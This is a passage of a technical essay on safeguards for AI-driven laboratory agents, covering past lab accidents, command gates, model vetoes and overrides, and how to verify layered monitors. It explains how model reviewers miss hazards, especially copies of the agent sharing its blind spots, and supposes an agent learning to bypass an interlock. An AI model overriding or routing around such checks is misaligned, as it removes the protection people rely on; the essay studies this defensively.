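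The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54" and a dose of 6 units out of the 202 requested. The operator was used to harmless stops, so she pressed the key to continue, and the machine fired again. The video monitor was unplugged, and the intercom was broken. The patient died five months later. AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day but could not reproduce the fault, and the hospital resumed treatments on 7 April. Four days later, the same operator made the same quick correction, and a second patient received a fatal overdose.

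The display was wrong because the beam was so intense that it saturated the chambers measuring the dose, which then gave a low reading. This kind of sensor failure is especially dangerous because the reading becomes less reliable as the overdose gets larger.

The Therac-20 contained the same software error. At the University of Chicago, a Therac-20 blew fuses and tripped breakers as often as three times a week when new students practised on it, then stopped doing so for months. After the accidents in Tyler, Frank Borger, a physicist at the university, traced the blown fuses to the students' unusual ways of editing the settings. The machine's independent circuits had kept the beam off each time.

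This is the best evidence among the three accidents for an engineered safeguard, because the same error occurred in a machine with the hardware and in one without it. The Therac-20's designers only had to specify the dangerous state of the beam. The circuits then worked whatever the cause, so the designers didn't need to foresee the software error. This qualifies the pattern in the table, because an interlock can catch an unforeseen fault if it leads to a state that someone foresaw.

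The interlocks also hid the fault. The Chicago staff saw the blown fuses as a nuisance, and nobody connected them with a dangerous error until patients in Texas had died. Investigating every trip might have exposed the error earlier, although Borger took two months to find the link even when he was looking for it.

Interlocks like the Therac-20's would very likely have prevented the overdoses in Tyler. *Safety analysis of the Therac-25* reports that AECL later retrofitted some interlocks that worked independently of the computer. A simulation gate would probably have missed the error unless it reproduced the operator's typing speed, since even tests on the real machine missed it at first. A model watching the display might have questioned a dose of 6 units right after a correction. But it would have seen the same false reading as the operator, and such faults were routine. A therapist at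 another clinic reported an average of 40 low-dose faults on some days.

Leveson and Turner warn against blaming the accidents on a single software bug, because fixing each bug as it appeared did not make the machine safe.

### Texas Tech, 2010

On 7 January 2010, a graduate student lost three fingers, burned his hands and face, and injured an eye in an explosion at a Texas Tech University chemistry laboratory. The Chemical Safety Board's *Texas Tech University Laboratory Explosion* reports that he was working on a new explosive compound for a project on detecting explosives. The two professors in charge had limited each synthesis to 100 milligrams, but they had told only some students and assumed that those students would tell the others.

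None of the students the investigators interviewed knew of a strict 100 mg limit. They thought they should make "very small amounts", around 200 to 300 mg. The injured student and a first-year student he was mentoring needed more material for their tests and wanted it all from one batch. They decided to make about 10 grams, 100 times the limit, without consulting the professors, which no written rule required them to do. They had found that small samples of the compound did not explode on impact when wet, and they assumed a larger amount would behave the same way. The compound detonated while the injured student was stirring it in a mortar.

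The laboratory had a warning about three years earlier, when a student in the same research groups mixed up the units and made 30 grams of a known explosive. A professor happened to ask about the amount at a group meeting, then immediately divided the material into smaller portions. The student who was later injured saw this, but nobody reported it outside the groups.

If an automated system had been dispensing the reagents, a permissive with a 100 mg limit would have blocked both the 10-gram and 30-gram batches. It would also have needed to track the total across batches. But this is an inference about a different laboratory, because these students worked by hand and could have weighed out the reagents themselves.

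The software would have enforced whatever limit it was given, so someone would also have had to choose the right one. After the accident, the project's safety board recommended a limit of 500 mg because the US Navy had judged that this amount could injure a person but not permanently. The Texas Tech professors considered that too risky and chose 50 mg.

The other engineered safeguards would probably have done little. A trip could not have stopped a detonation, and the students already knew the compound could explode, so a warning from the checker would have added nothing. A model reviewing the plan might well have objected to a 100-fold increase, even if nobody had told it about the limit. It would have been most useful for questioning the students' assumption about wet material, which no fixed rule covered. But it could also have accepted their small-scale tests as evidence, as the students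 did.

### University of Hawaii, 2016

On 16 March 2016, a tank of hydrogen, oxygen and carbon dioxide exploded at the University of Hawaii at Mānoa, and a postdoctoral researcher lost her arm. Her laboratory fed the gases to bacteria that make raw material for bioplastics, and at first mixed them just before they entered the culture. To simplify the supply, she and the professor who led the work decided to mix them in advance in a 50-litre tank. The manufacturer had designed the tank for dry air and warned against using it for flammable gases.

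The UC Center for Laboratory Safety's *Report to the University of Hawaii at Manoa on the Hydrogen/Oxygen Explosion* (2016) found that the team considered the process safe because the pressure stayed well below the tank's rating of 140 pounds per square inch. The last filling reached 117, and a relief valve would have opened only at about 165. The danger came from the composition of the gas. The researcher filled the tank 11 times, and every mixture was explosive. The investigators concluded that static electricity most likely ignited the last one when she touched the pressure gauge to switch it off.

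The researcher measured the composition of a gas sample after each of the first ten fillings to check that the bacteria would get the right mixture. An engineered safeguard needs a limit as well as a measurement, and the laboratory had set a safety limit for pressure but not for composition.

A permissive could have kept the oxygen valve closed while the tank contained hydrogen. An incompatibility checker would almost certainly have flagged the two gases, but the bacteria needed both, so the team would have had to approve the pair for ordinary work. A checker that does not check amounts might then have allowed the same pair in a 50-litre tank. A faster trip would not have helped, because the mixture detonated almost as soon as it ignited.

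Several warning signs preceded the accident. In her meeting notes from October 2015, the researcher mentioned papers on experiments that kept oxygen below the explosive range, and asked whether higher levels would be safe at a larger scale. The investigators found no answer. Weeks before the accident, she told the professor that she had received electric shocks from the tank and from a smaller vessel. The day before, she heard a crack inside the smaller vessel when she pressed the button on its gauge, and found the dishes inside singed and broken. The professor told her not to use that vessel again. She continued to use the tank, which had the same model of gauge.

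No simple rule would have linked a question in meeting notes, static shocks and a cracking sound. A model given all three might have recognised that something was igniting the gas and that the tank could ignite next. This is the strongest case for learned judgment among the three accidents, but it's also the most speculative. The researchers knew that the mixture was hazardous and still treated the crack as an anomaly, and a model might have done the same. It would also have needed to be told about the shocks and the crack, and it would not have received spoken reports to a professor.

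A safety inspection in January 2016 missed the danger even though the tank was already in the laboratory. In its second report, the UC Center for Laboratory Safety notes that the inspectors' checklist had two questions about storing gas cylinders and none about using them safely. Hawaii's workplace safety agency later cited the university for 15 violations, with fines of up to $115,500, according to Chemistry World's *University cited for 15 safety violations related to a blast*.

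A university technician who replaced the tank's leaking seals before its first use probably would have objected if he had known that the tank was for hydrogen. He knew that hydrogen tanks have special requirements and told the investigators that he would have refused the job, but he assumed that the tank was for air.

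## How should interlocks and model judgment be combined?

Most laboratories will want both fixed safeguards and model judgment, because fixed safeguards miss hazards that nobody has specified and models miss hazards that any safety manual lists. They then have to decide which to follow when the two disagree. The evidence so far favours giving fixed logic final authority over each command, letting the model add stops, and having the model draft rules for people to approve. The case for letting a model lift a block is much weaker. Most of this evidence comes from simulations or work outside laboratories, so these conclusions could change.

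Two situations on the reactor bench show how the arrangements differ.

- Unrecorded bleach. The inventory lists the waste bottle as empty, but it is half full of bleach, and a camera shows the liquid. The agent asks to rinse acid into it.
- Outdated limit. A chemist has switched to a solvent that boils at 150 °C, and a technician has raised the hardware trip to 120 °C. Nobody has updated the command gate, which still refuses anything above 75 °C. At 2 a.m. the agent asks for 95 °C, which would be safe.

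### The model proposes and fixed logic decides

In the simplest arrangement, the agent can request any action, but a command reaches the instrument only if the gate passes it. The gate passes the acid rinse because the record wrongly lists the bottle as empty, and the bottle gives off chlorine. The gate also blocks the request for 95 °C, so the bench sits idle until someone changes the limit in the morning.

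A missed hazard therefore results in the full harm of the accident, unless a trip or a ventilated enclosure limits it. A false alarm wastes time on every run until someone corrects the rule.

In *LabEvolver*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) tried this arrangement on a real robot arm with a balance and a water-quality meter. The agent had to bring a solution to a mildly acidic pH of 5 by choosing what to pour and how much. Before each action, a gate checked that the request was well formed, fitted the experiment's progress, and was physically feasible. For example, the gate would not let the arm pick up the pH meter while it still held a test tube. After a refusal, the agent received the reason and planned again.

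Three language models reached the target with this gate. DeepSeek-V4-Pro ran into 2 refusals and took about 15 minutes, while the much smaller Qwen3.5-35B-A3B ran into 15 and took about 39 minutes. The gate apparently let a weak planner finish the job, though slowly. The results seem to rest on one run per model.

Wang and colleagues then gave the agent a memory of earlier runs, including which actions the gate had blocked and why. The average number of refusals fell from 6 to 0.67 per run. Fewer refusals save time and put fewer demands on the gate. But the count would fall whether the agent had learned to avoid bad actions or just to make requests that the gate accepts. It also excludes any unsafe action that the gate allowed.

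### The model may add a stop but never lift one

A laboratory can keep the gate and give the model a veto:

allow = (gate approves) ∧ (model does not object)

The model may now detect the liquid in the waste bottle and flag the rinse as unsafe. If it misses the liquid, the acid flows, as it would have without the model. The gate still rejects the request for 95 °C, because the model cannot lift the gate's limit. However bad the model is, a missed hazard does no more harm than before, but the model adds its own false alarms to the gate's.

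No laboratory study seems to have measured this combination. The nearest figures come from *AutoSpec* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which compared expert-written rules with a language model on recorded agent sessions that people had labelled as safe or unsafe. Some agents controlled simulated household robots, which might carry a liquid near electronics. Others ran computer code and might delete important files.

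The first two rows of the table give the published counts, and the other two are calculated from them. Some entries are ranges because the counts do not show whether the rules and the model missed the same sessions.

| Who can block | Robots: missed, of 52 unsafe | Robots: false alarms | Code: missed, of 38 unsafe | Code: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 35 | 0 | 1 | 31 |
| Model alone | 4 | 9 | 12 | 0 |
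| Either one | 0 to 4 | 9 | 0 to 1 | 31 |
| Rules, but the model may lift a block | 35 to 39 | 0 | 12 to 13 | 0 |

The household rules were too narrow. Adding the model's veto would have cut the missed sessions from 35 to at most 4, but it would have caused nine false alarms. The code rules were too broad, so a veto would have gained almost nothing. Letting the model lift blocks would have removed all 31 false alarms but let through 12 or 13 unsafe sessions instead of one.

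A laboratory should therefore find out whether its rules tend to miss hazards or block safe steps before it adds a model. It should also expect more false alarms per real one than in these figures, because about half of the household sessions were unsafe, while very few laboratory steps are.

A veto can still make things worse, for instance by shutting off the coolant halfway through a reaction. *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* proposes that missed deadlines, poor measurements and thin safety margins should trigger predefined abort procedures, though the full design has not yet been tested on hardware. A model's objection should likewise start a shutdown sequence that an engineer has already checked, instead of commands that the model composes on the spot. Objections are least disruptive before a step begins, when the safe response is usually just to wait.

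### The model drafts rules, people approve them and code enforces them

A model can also draft limits and rules for the interlocks before the experiment. In the case of the outdated limit, it could read the new solvent's data sheet and draft a limit of 110 °C. Once a chemist checks and signs it, the gate allows 95 °C on every later run. For the waste bottle, the model might draft a rule that blocks any transfer into a bottle whose weight does not match the inventory.

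The chemist makes each decision once, with time to look things up. But a mistake the chemist misses stays in the software. A missing rule leaves the same gap in every run, and a rule that is too broad keeps blocking safe work. Such consistent mistakes are easier to find than intermittent ones, though, and only need to be corrected once.

*LabGuard* is the fullest test of the drafting step. It uses a language model to translate a written safety rule into six fields that software can check, with acid and bleach as the example.

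| Field | Value for a rule against mixing hydrochloric acid with bleach |
|---|---|
| Type of rule | Chemical incompatibility |
| Substances | Hydrochloric acid, sodium hypochlorite |
| Actions covered | Pour, transfer, mix |
| Condition | The destination must not already contain an incompatible substance |
| Severity | High |
| Response | Block |

Ordinary software then turns the fields into a monitor, a small program that checks for violations. The software picks a prewritten check for that type of rule and fills in the substances and any numbers. It rejects a draft that names an unknown substance or contains a condition it can't evaluate. The monitor runs the check whenever the robot is about to perform one of the listed actions, and no language model runs during the experiment.

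To train the translator, the researchers collected 203 rules: 71 from laboratory safety manuals, 62 from public hazard statements, 20 from chemical references and 50 written by experts. Paraphrases expanded the set to 812 examples, which five people reviewed. They then tested the translator on rules from whichever source had been left out of training, and ran the resulting monitors in a simulated laboratory.

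| Translator | Conditions recovered exactly | Unsafe events | False interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern matching | 15.8% | 34.2% | 8.3% |
| Language model before tuning | 11.4% | 39.5% | 11.3% |
| Final version | 23.1% | 23.8% | 6.2% |

The fall from 39.5% to 23.8% in *LabGuard* shows the benefit of a better translator, but not how much the monitors themselves help. The abstract calls it the reduction "after monitor compilation", which sounds like a comparison between runs without monitors and runs with them, but in the results table 39.5% is the figure for the untuned translator, whose rules also ran as monitors. Pattern matching, which needs no language model, did better than the untuned model. Results also varied by six to nine percentage points between sources, so the tuned translator's gain over pattern matching is uncertain.

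The final translator recovered the exact condition for only 23.1% of rules. This measure is strict, since it can treat "temp > 80" and "80 < temp" as different. Many checks also need only the correct substances and actions from the translator, because prewritten code supplies the rest. But a draft that changed a limit from 60 °C to 80 °C would also count as a mismatch, and it could hurt someone on a real bench. A person would have to read every draft to tell the harmless mismatches from the dangerous ones.

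In the experiments, people reviewed the training examples, but nobody approved the translator's drafts. The drafts went to the simulator after only an automatic format check. A separate replay of 70 unsafe and 30 safe scenarios gives some idea of what careful approval could add. The trained translator's rules caught 41 of the unsafe scenarios and wrongly flagged 7 safe ones. Rules based on human labels, which are roughly what a perfect reviewer would approve, caught 54 and wrongly flagged 4. Without any monitors, the replay counted 7 unsafe scenarios as caught.

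Every version missed the other 16 because the software had no check of the right type. It did not, for example, track reactions that give off heat. A chemist could approve a perfectly worded rule about runaway reactions, but it would have no effect until a programmer wrote the code to enforce it.

Some of the benefit came from a filter that only limits the arm's position and speed and does not depend on translated rules. In a pouring task designed to provoke unsafe behaviour, this filter by itself cut violations from 2.8 to 0.9 per attempt, while the full system cut them to 0.6.

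Rules can also improve with use. Ma and colleagues start with expert rules and a set of labelled sessions. Their software collects the sessions the rules got wrong and searches for a small edit that separates the missed hazards from the false alarms. It keeps the edit if the overall score improves, then repeats. On the reactor bench, the software might add an exception to the 75 °C limit for solvents on a high-boiling list.

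The refined rules caught all 38 unsafe code sessions and raised 2 false alarms. On the household robots, they missed 3 of 52 unsafe sessions and raised 4 false alarms. The collection contained only 52 unsafe sessions, so the test seems to include sessions used to develop the rules, and the robot result probably overstates the rules' accuracy. The method is also limited to combining properties that programmers have already defined. If none of them describes the temperature of the coolant leaving the jacket, refinement cannot produce a rule about it.

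Approval matters for these edits too, because a method that removes false alarms can gradually weaken a rule that is rarely needed. Bayer CropScience's operators weakened a safeguard in a similar way by hand.

### The model may override a rule

If the model can lift the gate's limit, the agent can heat to 95 °C at 2 a.m. and the laboratory saves a night. But if nobody had changed the solvent and the model relied on an old log entry about a different one, it would lift the limit for a solvent that boils at 82 °C, leaving only the hardware trip as protection. With this arrangement, a missed hazard removes the protection of a correct rule. A false alarm, in which the model wrongly leaves a block in place, loses the same amount of time as under fixed logic.

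Whether to let the model override the gate depends on what the rule protects. Suppose the gate blocks 100 requests a year, 95 of them safe and 5 dangerous, and the model lifts 90% of the mistaken blocks and 10% of the correct ones. It frees about 86 safe requests a year and lets through one dangerous request every two years. The override is worthwhile only if a dangerous request does less than about 171 times as much harm as a mistaken block (85.5 divided by 0.5). If a mistaken block wastes an hour, that limit is about a month of working time. The override could be acceptable for a rule that prevents wasted samples, but not for one that prevents burns.

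The temperature permissive at Bayer shows how a sensible override can go wrong. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that the vessel's first design used a minimum of 85 °C, which proved too cool to destroy the methomyl. Engineers raised the minimum to 135 °C and added a heater, but operators told investigators that the heater could bring the solvent to only about 130 °C. The permissive therefore blocked ordinary starts. Some operators bypassed it once the solvent was within 5 to 10 degrees of the target and opened the feed valve by hand. The heat of the reaction then raised the temperature the rest of the way.

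This worked as long as the vessel held hot solvent to dilute the methomyl. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the interlock was also meant to prevent anyone from adding methomyl before filling the vessel with clean solvent and heating it. In August 2008, the operators forgot to add the solvent. Their reason for the bypass applied only when the temperature was a few degrees too low, but the bypass also let them add methomyl with no solvent in the vessel.

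An agent could acquire the same habit. LabEvolver's memory promotes advice that has worked before and gradually drops advice that goes unused. If such an agent could also lift rules, each successful start would strengthen a note that the bypass works at 130 °C. A narrower change would have been safer at Bayer, such as a stronger heater, or a tested lower limit with a separate check that the vessel contained solvent.

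The best argument for an override is that obeying a rule in an emergency may be more dangerous than breaking it. Formosa's operators did need to open a valve that the interlock held closed. But engineers had foreseen that need and could have designed the interlock to allow for it, for instance by letting the valve open when sensors showed that one reactor was overheating and another was empty and ready to receive its contents. In an emergency that nobody has foreseen, the agent can call a person. A very fast reaction may leave no time for that, but there is no evidence that a model would choose well in those few seconds.

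### The dispute over rules and judgment

Government guidance takes the strictest position. In December 2025, the American and Australian cyber security agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC) and seven other national agencies published advice for operators of critical infrastructure. It says that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, the systems that control physical equipment. The agencies' reasons are that AI may be too unreliable for critical decisions and may give operators plausible but false information. They also want operators to limit AI's control of equipment without a person involved, and to keep a way to return to conventional automation or manual control.

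The advice covers places such as dams and water treatment plants, where one mistake can harm a whole town, so it does not directly apply to a small reactor. It is also based on general properties of language models and includes no measured failure rate. A stronger objection is that it does not distinguish between letting a model approve an action and letting it refuse one. A model that objects to the acid rinse is making a safety decision, and forbidding the objection would leave the chemist with only the faulty inventory. The agencies may not intend to forbid such objections, because they list early warnings of equipment faults among the possible uses of AI, though mainly for predictive models other than language models.

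Their warnings about operators also apply to a veto. False alarms distract operators and cause needless downtime, and operators who depend on AI may miss whatever it misses. A technician who used to glance at the waste bottle may stop once a camera monitors it.

ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) discusses AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and AI that helps design safety functions. A planned companion with worked examples, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, was still a committee draft in April 2026.

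Other researchers put more weight on judgment. Sun and colleagues call for better safety reasoning in laboratory models. They describe robot software as moving away from rigid, rule-based designs towards a reasoning model that plans and a faster system that acts. The newer design copes better with new situations, but it can turn a planning mistake directly into a physical hazard. Ma and colleagues call hand-written rules brittle, because an agent gains new tools while its rules stay the same, and because harmless actions can be dangerous in combination. Wang and colleagues accept that the human-written rules in LabEvolver may limit how it adapts to new kinds of failure. The argument for judgment is especially strong in research, where researchers are looking for unexpected results and no rulebook covers events such as a colourless solution turning brown.

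The best reply uses these researchers' own results, including the drop in models' scores when Sun and colleagues removed the multiple-choice options. They conclude that models with explicit reasoning assess risk better, but their figures are mixed. OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, underestimated the danger in 45.7% of the dangerous tasks, compared with 28.6% for GPT-4o, an older model without explicit reasoning. Newer models may do better, but an unexpected result rarely calls for lifting a rule. The safest response to the brown solution is usually to pause and ask someone, which a model with only a veto can do. Delley and colleagues divide the work similarly, using fixed checks before a run and having scientists interpret ambiguous results.

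*Safe-SDL* proposes that the architecture enforce safety, so that safety doesn't depend on the model's plan being correct. A small trusted program, the safety kernel, makes the final decision on each command, and people can review new or high-risk plans. A laboratory could grant the system more autonomy after it has run without an incident, typically for hundreds of operations. Such a record is limited evidence that serious accidents are rare, since even 300 operations without an incident are compatible with a true rate of about one accident per 100 operations.

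A kernel can enforce only the rules that someone has written, and rules that block too much invite workarounds. KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012) cites a 2006 German study in which people had defeated about 37% of protective devices on machinery, temporarily or permanently. Often there was no safe way to set up the machine or find a fault. According to DGUV, the German accident insurers' association, the study covered metalworking machines. EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022) reports on a later survey of 840 safety specialists, which found tampering on more than a quarter of machines, mostly tolerated by managers, and linked it to about 10,000 injuries a year. The first percentage counts protective devices and the second counts machines, so they do not show that the problem has shrunk.

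A student whose run fails every night because of an outdated limit has much the same motive as those machine operators. This is a serious problem for strict architectures. To solve it, the laboratory needs a quick, legitimate way to change a bad rule, rather than a model override, which would be a workaround that is always available. At 2 a.m., the agent could file a request to raise the 75 °C limit, attach the solvent's data sheet, and run experiments below 75 °C for the rest of the night. The chemist could approve or reject the request first thing in the morning, before anyone is tempted to switch off the gate.

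## How is a combined design verified?

The heater on the reactor bench could have three safeguards: a model that reviews each command, a command gate and an over-temperature trip. Good test results for each safeguard don't show how often the vessel will overheat, because all three may fail together for the same reason. Process engineers handle this in a fixed order. They identify what could go wrong, decide how much of the risk each safeguard has to remove, test each safeguard separately, test the whole arrangement with deliberate faults, and repeat the affected steps after every change.

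### Finding the hazards

In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), people who know the equipment go through it section by section. They combine guide words such as "no", "more", "reverse" and "other than" with quantities such as flow, temperature and composition. On the bench, "no flow" in the cooling line corresponds to the blocked hose, and "other than" the intended composition in the feed line corresponds to the wrong label. Considering "reverse flow" in the drain lets the team find a new fault, in which waste could siphon back into the reactor. For each deviation, the team writes down the causes, the consequences and any existing safeguard.

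HAZOP suits pipes and vessels, but an agent's mistakes more often involve a valid command sent at the wrong time or a wrong belief about the bench. Nancy Leveson, who investigated the Therac-25 overdoses, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which suits these mistakes better. The analyst diagrams who commands what and which information comes back, then checks each command for four ways it could be unsafe.

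| How a command can be unsafe | Example on the bench |
|---|---|
| The agent doesn't send it when the bench needs it | The vessel is warming by itself, and the agent doesn't stop the feed |
| The agent sends it when it is dangerous | The agent asks for 95 °C with a solvent that boils at 82 °C |
| The agent sends it too early, too late or in the wrong order | The agent starts heating after pumping all the reagents into a cold vessel |
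| Its effect lasts too long or ends too soon | The agent crashes, and the heater stays at 75 °C all night |

The analyst then asks why the agent would do each of these things. The agent might request 95 °C because the bench's record lists the solvent that boils at 150 °C, although somebody has switched back to the old one. The diagram shows that the reviewing model also reads this record and that the gate uses it to look up the temperature limit. Testing the reviewer and the gate separately would probably not reveal that both depend on the same record as the agent.

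Anderson and Dennis want the analysis to cover the robot in its actual task and location, in every phase of its life, and in both normal and abnormal operation. They add that a good analysis can show that a safeguard is unnecessary, and that autonomy alone does not always justify one. An agent that only chooses the order in which to measure finished samples may need little protection beyond what the instrument already has.

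### Dividing the risk between safeguards

The next step is to decide how much each safeguard has to contribute. Layer-of-protection analysis starts with how often a dangerous situation arises and multiplies by the chance that each safeguard fails to stop it. Suppose the agent sends five unsafe heating commands a year, the reviewer misses 10% of them, and the gate misses 1%. The trip has a single channel with yearly tests and a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.00876. If the failures are independent, the accident rate is

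5 × 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.00876 = 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ per year,

or about one accident in 23,000 years.

Now suppose that in 5% of cases a stale record defeats both the reviewer and the gate. That path alone gives

5 × 0.05 × 0.00876 = 2.2 × 10⁻³ per year,

or about one accident in 460 years. This is 50 times the first figure, and none of the three safeguards has become worse at its own test.

Cutting the reviewer's miss rate for unsafe commands from 10% to 1% would lower the total risk by less than 2%, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from the stale record. Halving the share of cases with a stale record would almost halve the total risk. A technician could check the solvent at the bottle before each campaign, or the gate could keep the lower limit until someone signs off on a change.

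The 5% is a share of the unsafe commands. It may be much larger than the share of records that are wrong, because a wrong record is a common reason for a competent agent to send an unsafe command, as with the acid and bleach.

The calculation must also include demands that the agent doesn't cause. A blocked cooling line or a broken heater controller might make the bench overheat once in ten years, and neither the reviewer nor the gate can prevent that. The table adds this path for a laboratory that accepts at most one overheated vessel in 1,000 years, or 0.001 a year. The two-channel trip has a PFD of about 0.0005.

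| Design | From the agent's commands | From equipment faults | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-channel trip, all failures independent | 0.00004 | 0.00088 | 0.0009 |
| One-channel trip, shared stale record | 0.0022 | 0.00088 | 0.0031 |
| Two-channel trip, shared stale record | 0.00013 | 0.00005 | 0.0002 |
| The same, with no credit for the reviewer | 0.00015 | 0.00005 | 0.0002 |

The first design meets the target only under an assumption that the hazard analysis has already contradicted. With the stale record included, the same design misses the target by a factor of three. Adding a second trip channel brings it within the target. The last row shows that the reviewer can then be kept as an extra precaution but left out of the calculation, so the laboratory doesn't need to know how good the reviewer is.

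Under IEC 61511, the process industry's standard, designers can claim a risk reduction factor of at most 10 for a safeguard in the ordinary control system. Unless the laboratory builds the gate to the standard for safety functions, the assumed miss rate should therefore be 10% rather than 1%. The last design would still meet the target, at about 0.0004 a year.

All these results require the trip limit to be independent of the record. If a technician reads the same stale entry and raises the limit to 120 °C, all three safeguards fail together, and the 0.25 unsafe commands a year cause one accident every four years.

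The first number in the calculation, five unsafe commands a year, is the hardest to justify. Nobody seems to have published such a rate for any laboratory agent, so a laboratory would have to estimate it from its own logs of refused commands and trips.

### When the reviewer is a copy of the agent

Many laboratories will be tempted to use the same model as both agent and reviewer. If they do, multiplying the two error rates is hard to justify, even if no record is stale.

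Suppose nine out of ten dangerous commands are easy to recognise, and a model misses 1% of them. The tenth is of a kind that the model usually mistakes for safe, and it misses 91% of those. Its average miss rate is 10%. If two copies reviewed every command and their errors were independent, 1% of dangerous commands would get past both. In fact 8.3% would, almost all of them the hard kind. With ten copies, 3.9% would still get past all ten, compared with one in ten billion if their errors were independent.

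A similar problem arises if the agent tends to make the same kinds of mistakes as the reviewer. Most of the unsafe commands that reach the reviewer are then the kind it finds hard to catch, and it misses 83% of them. A test with randomly chosen errors would still show a miss rate of 10%. In the calculation that assumes independent failures, using 83% instead of 10% raises the accident rate from 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ to 3.6 × 10⁻⁴ a year.

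These percentages are invented, and there seems to be no published measurement of how much copies of one model overlap in their mistakes about laboratory hazards. The overlap may be incomplete. In the ion-trap work, when Wang and colleagues asked the same model about the agent's difficulties in separate questions, it answered correctly, so a copy with a different context can succeed where the working agent is stuck. But a gap in the model's knowledge would be present in every copy. Models from different companies may share some gaps too, since they learn from much of the same text.

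Giving the reviewer different evidence probably helps more than giving it a different name. A reviewer that sees a camera image or the bottle's weight can notice a mistake in the record that any number of copies reading only the record would miss. The laboratory can measure how much the reviewer's errors overlap with the agent's by collecting the agent's actual mistakes and counting how many the reviewer misses.

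### Checking the gate by logic

A gate follows fixed rules, so a laboratory can prove some things about it without running thousands of trials. The heater permissive has seven conditions (coolant flow, shield, temperature, recipe, number of runs, reservation and signature). Each is true or false, so there are 2⁷ = 128 combinations, and the gate should allow exactly one. A computer can check them all in an instant. A tester should also try values around each limit, such as 75 and 75.1 °C, and inputs that are missing, out of date or in the wrong format.

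Checking a single decision can miss dangers that arise only from a sequence of events. A model checker is a program that explores every state a system can reach and looks for one that breaks a stated property. Suppose the heater must never be on while the shield is open. The checker starts with the shield closed and the heater off. The agent requests heat, and the gate allows it. A person then opens the shield, and nothing switches the heater off. The property fails after these two steps, and the checker prints them. The gate's logic was correct, but it checks the shield only when a command arrives, so the bench also needs an interlock that monitors the shield continuously.

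Model checkers usually work on a simplified model of the system, which may differ from the real code. According to Anderson and Dennis, some can run the actual program instead, including one for agents that follow explicit rules. They knew of no such tool that also let users express timing requirements, such as stopping within two seconds, so they suggested a watchdog timer that triggers a complete stop if the program responds too late.

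*Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* deals with time by writing its safety limits in signal temporal logic, a notation for conditions that must hold throughout a period. In the paper's example, the temperature and contact force must stay below their limits, and the robot must keep a minimum distance from protected glassware. Software divides the margin for each condition by a fixed scale so that it can compare degrees, newtons and centimetres, then takes the smallest result as the overall margin. If the vessel is 8 °C below its limit on a scale of 10 °C, the force is 6 N below its limit on a scale of 10 N, and the robot is 1 cm beyond its minimum distance on a scale of 5 cm, the scaled margins are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2. The overall margin is 0.2, and the robot's distance from the glassware is the condition closest to its limit. The software blocks further actions when the overall margin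 falls below a preset value, and it keeps checking while the agent waits for a reaction to finish.

A proof covers only the properties someone wrote down, and it assumes the inputs are correct. A verified gate can still allow 95 °C if the record lists the wrong solvent.

### How many tests are enough?

Logic can't establish how often a reviewing model misses a hazard, so the laboratory has to count. If the true miss rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no misses in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have 95% confidence that the rate is below p, the laboratory needs enough trials to bring this chance down to 5%:

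n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p).

| Claimed miss rate | Trials needed with no misses |
|---|---|
| Below 10% | 29 |
| Below 1% | 299 |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 |

With one miss, the laboratory needs more trials, 473 in total, to support a miss rate below 1%. If it fixes the fault instead, it has to restart the count, because the earlier trials tested a different version.

In the layered calculation, the reviewer needs 29 trials and the gate needs 299, for a total of 328. These trials support the two miss rates only separately. To show that the reviewer and gate together miss fewer than 0.1% of unsafe commands, the laboratory needs 2,995 trials of both on the same commands. The 328 trials are enough only if the reviewer and gate fail independently, which is in doubt.

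The trip needs no such trials, because its PFD comes from industrial failure data and its test interval.

Each trial must be an occasion when the safeguard should act. The agent in the Toronto campaign made 465 tool calls, but Liu and colleagues report that it never requested an unapproved method, so none of those calls counts as a trial of the check on approved methods. The trials must also resemble the dangerous commands this agent would send on this bench, in roughly the proportions it would send them.

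Benchmark questions rarely meet these conditions. Their writers choose questions that are clear enough to grade or hard enough to separate the models, and neither criterion has much to do with how often a hazard occurs. The model can usually infer from the question that there may be a hazard to find. Public questions may also have entered its training data. Even a correct written answer doesn't show that a pump would have stopped in a real experiment.

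The questions also often depend on one another. LABSHIELD, the benchmark with images from a robot's cameras, has 1,439 multiple-choice questions but only 164 tasks, nearly nine questions per task. A model that misreads one scene is likely to get several questions about it wrong. If the correlation between answers about the same task were 0.5, the 1,439 questions would carry about as much information as 294 independent ones. That is slightly too few to support a claim of 1%, and the models made far too many mistakes to support one anyway.

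*Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* proposes a stricter way to count, in which the basic unit is a complete episode, from when someone submits a task until it ends, rolls back or stops safely. If several episodes share a batch of materials, the batch counts as the independent unit in the analysis. Researchers have to set the thresholds before they see the results and keep failed and aborted episodes in the data.

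A laboratory could collect useful trials by saving every unsafe command its agent sends and replaying each one to the safeguards. If the agent sends five a year, collecting 29 would take about six years, so the laboratory will also need to write cases from the hazard analysis. It should describe the result as evidence about those cases, not as a measured rate for ordinary use.

### Testing the whole bench with deliberate faults

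In a hardware-in-the-loop test, real controllers run against a simulated process. For the bench, an engineer could keep the gate, the relay module and the contactor but replace the heater with a lamp and the thermocouple with a device that produces the same voltages. The engineer can then simulate a runaway reaction to 200 °C and see whether the lamp goes out. Nothing gets hot, so the test can run hundreds of times.

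The engineer can also introduce faults on purpose, which is called fault injection. The hazard analysis supplies the list.

| Injected fault | What should happen |
|---|---|
| The record lists the wrong solvent | The trip cuts the heater even if the reviewer and the gate approve |
| One thermocouple's signal freezes at 60 °C | The other trip channel cuts the heater |
| The gate loses its flow reading | The gate refuses the next heating command |
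| The agent crashes with the heater on | The bench goes to its safe state after a set time |
| The gate restarts in the middle of a campaign | The limits and running totals are unchanged |

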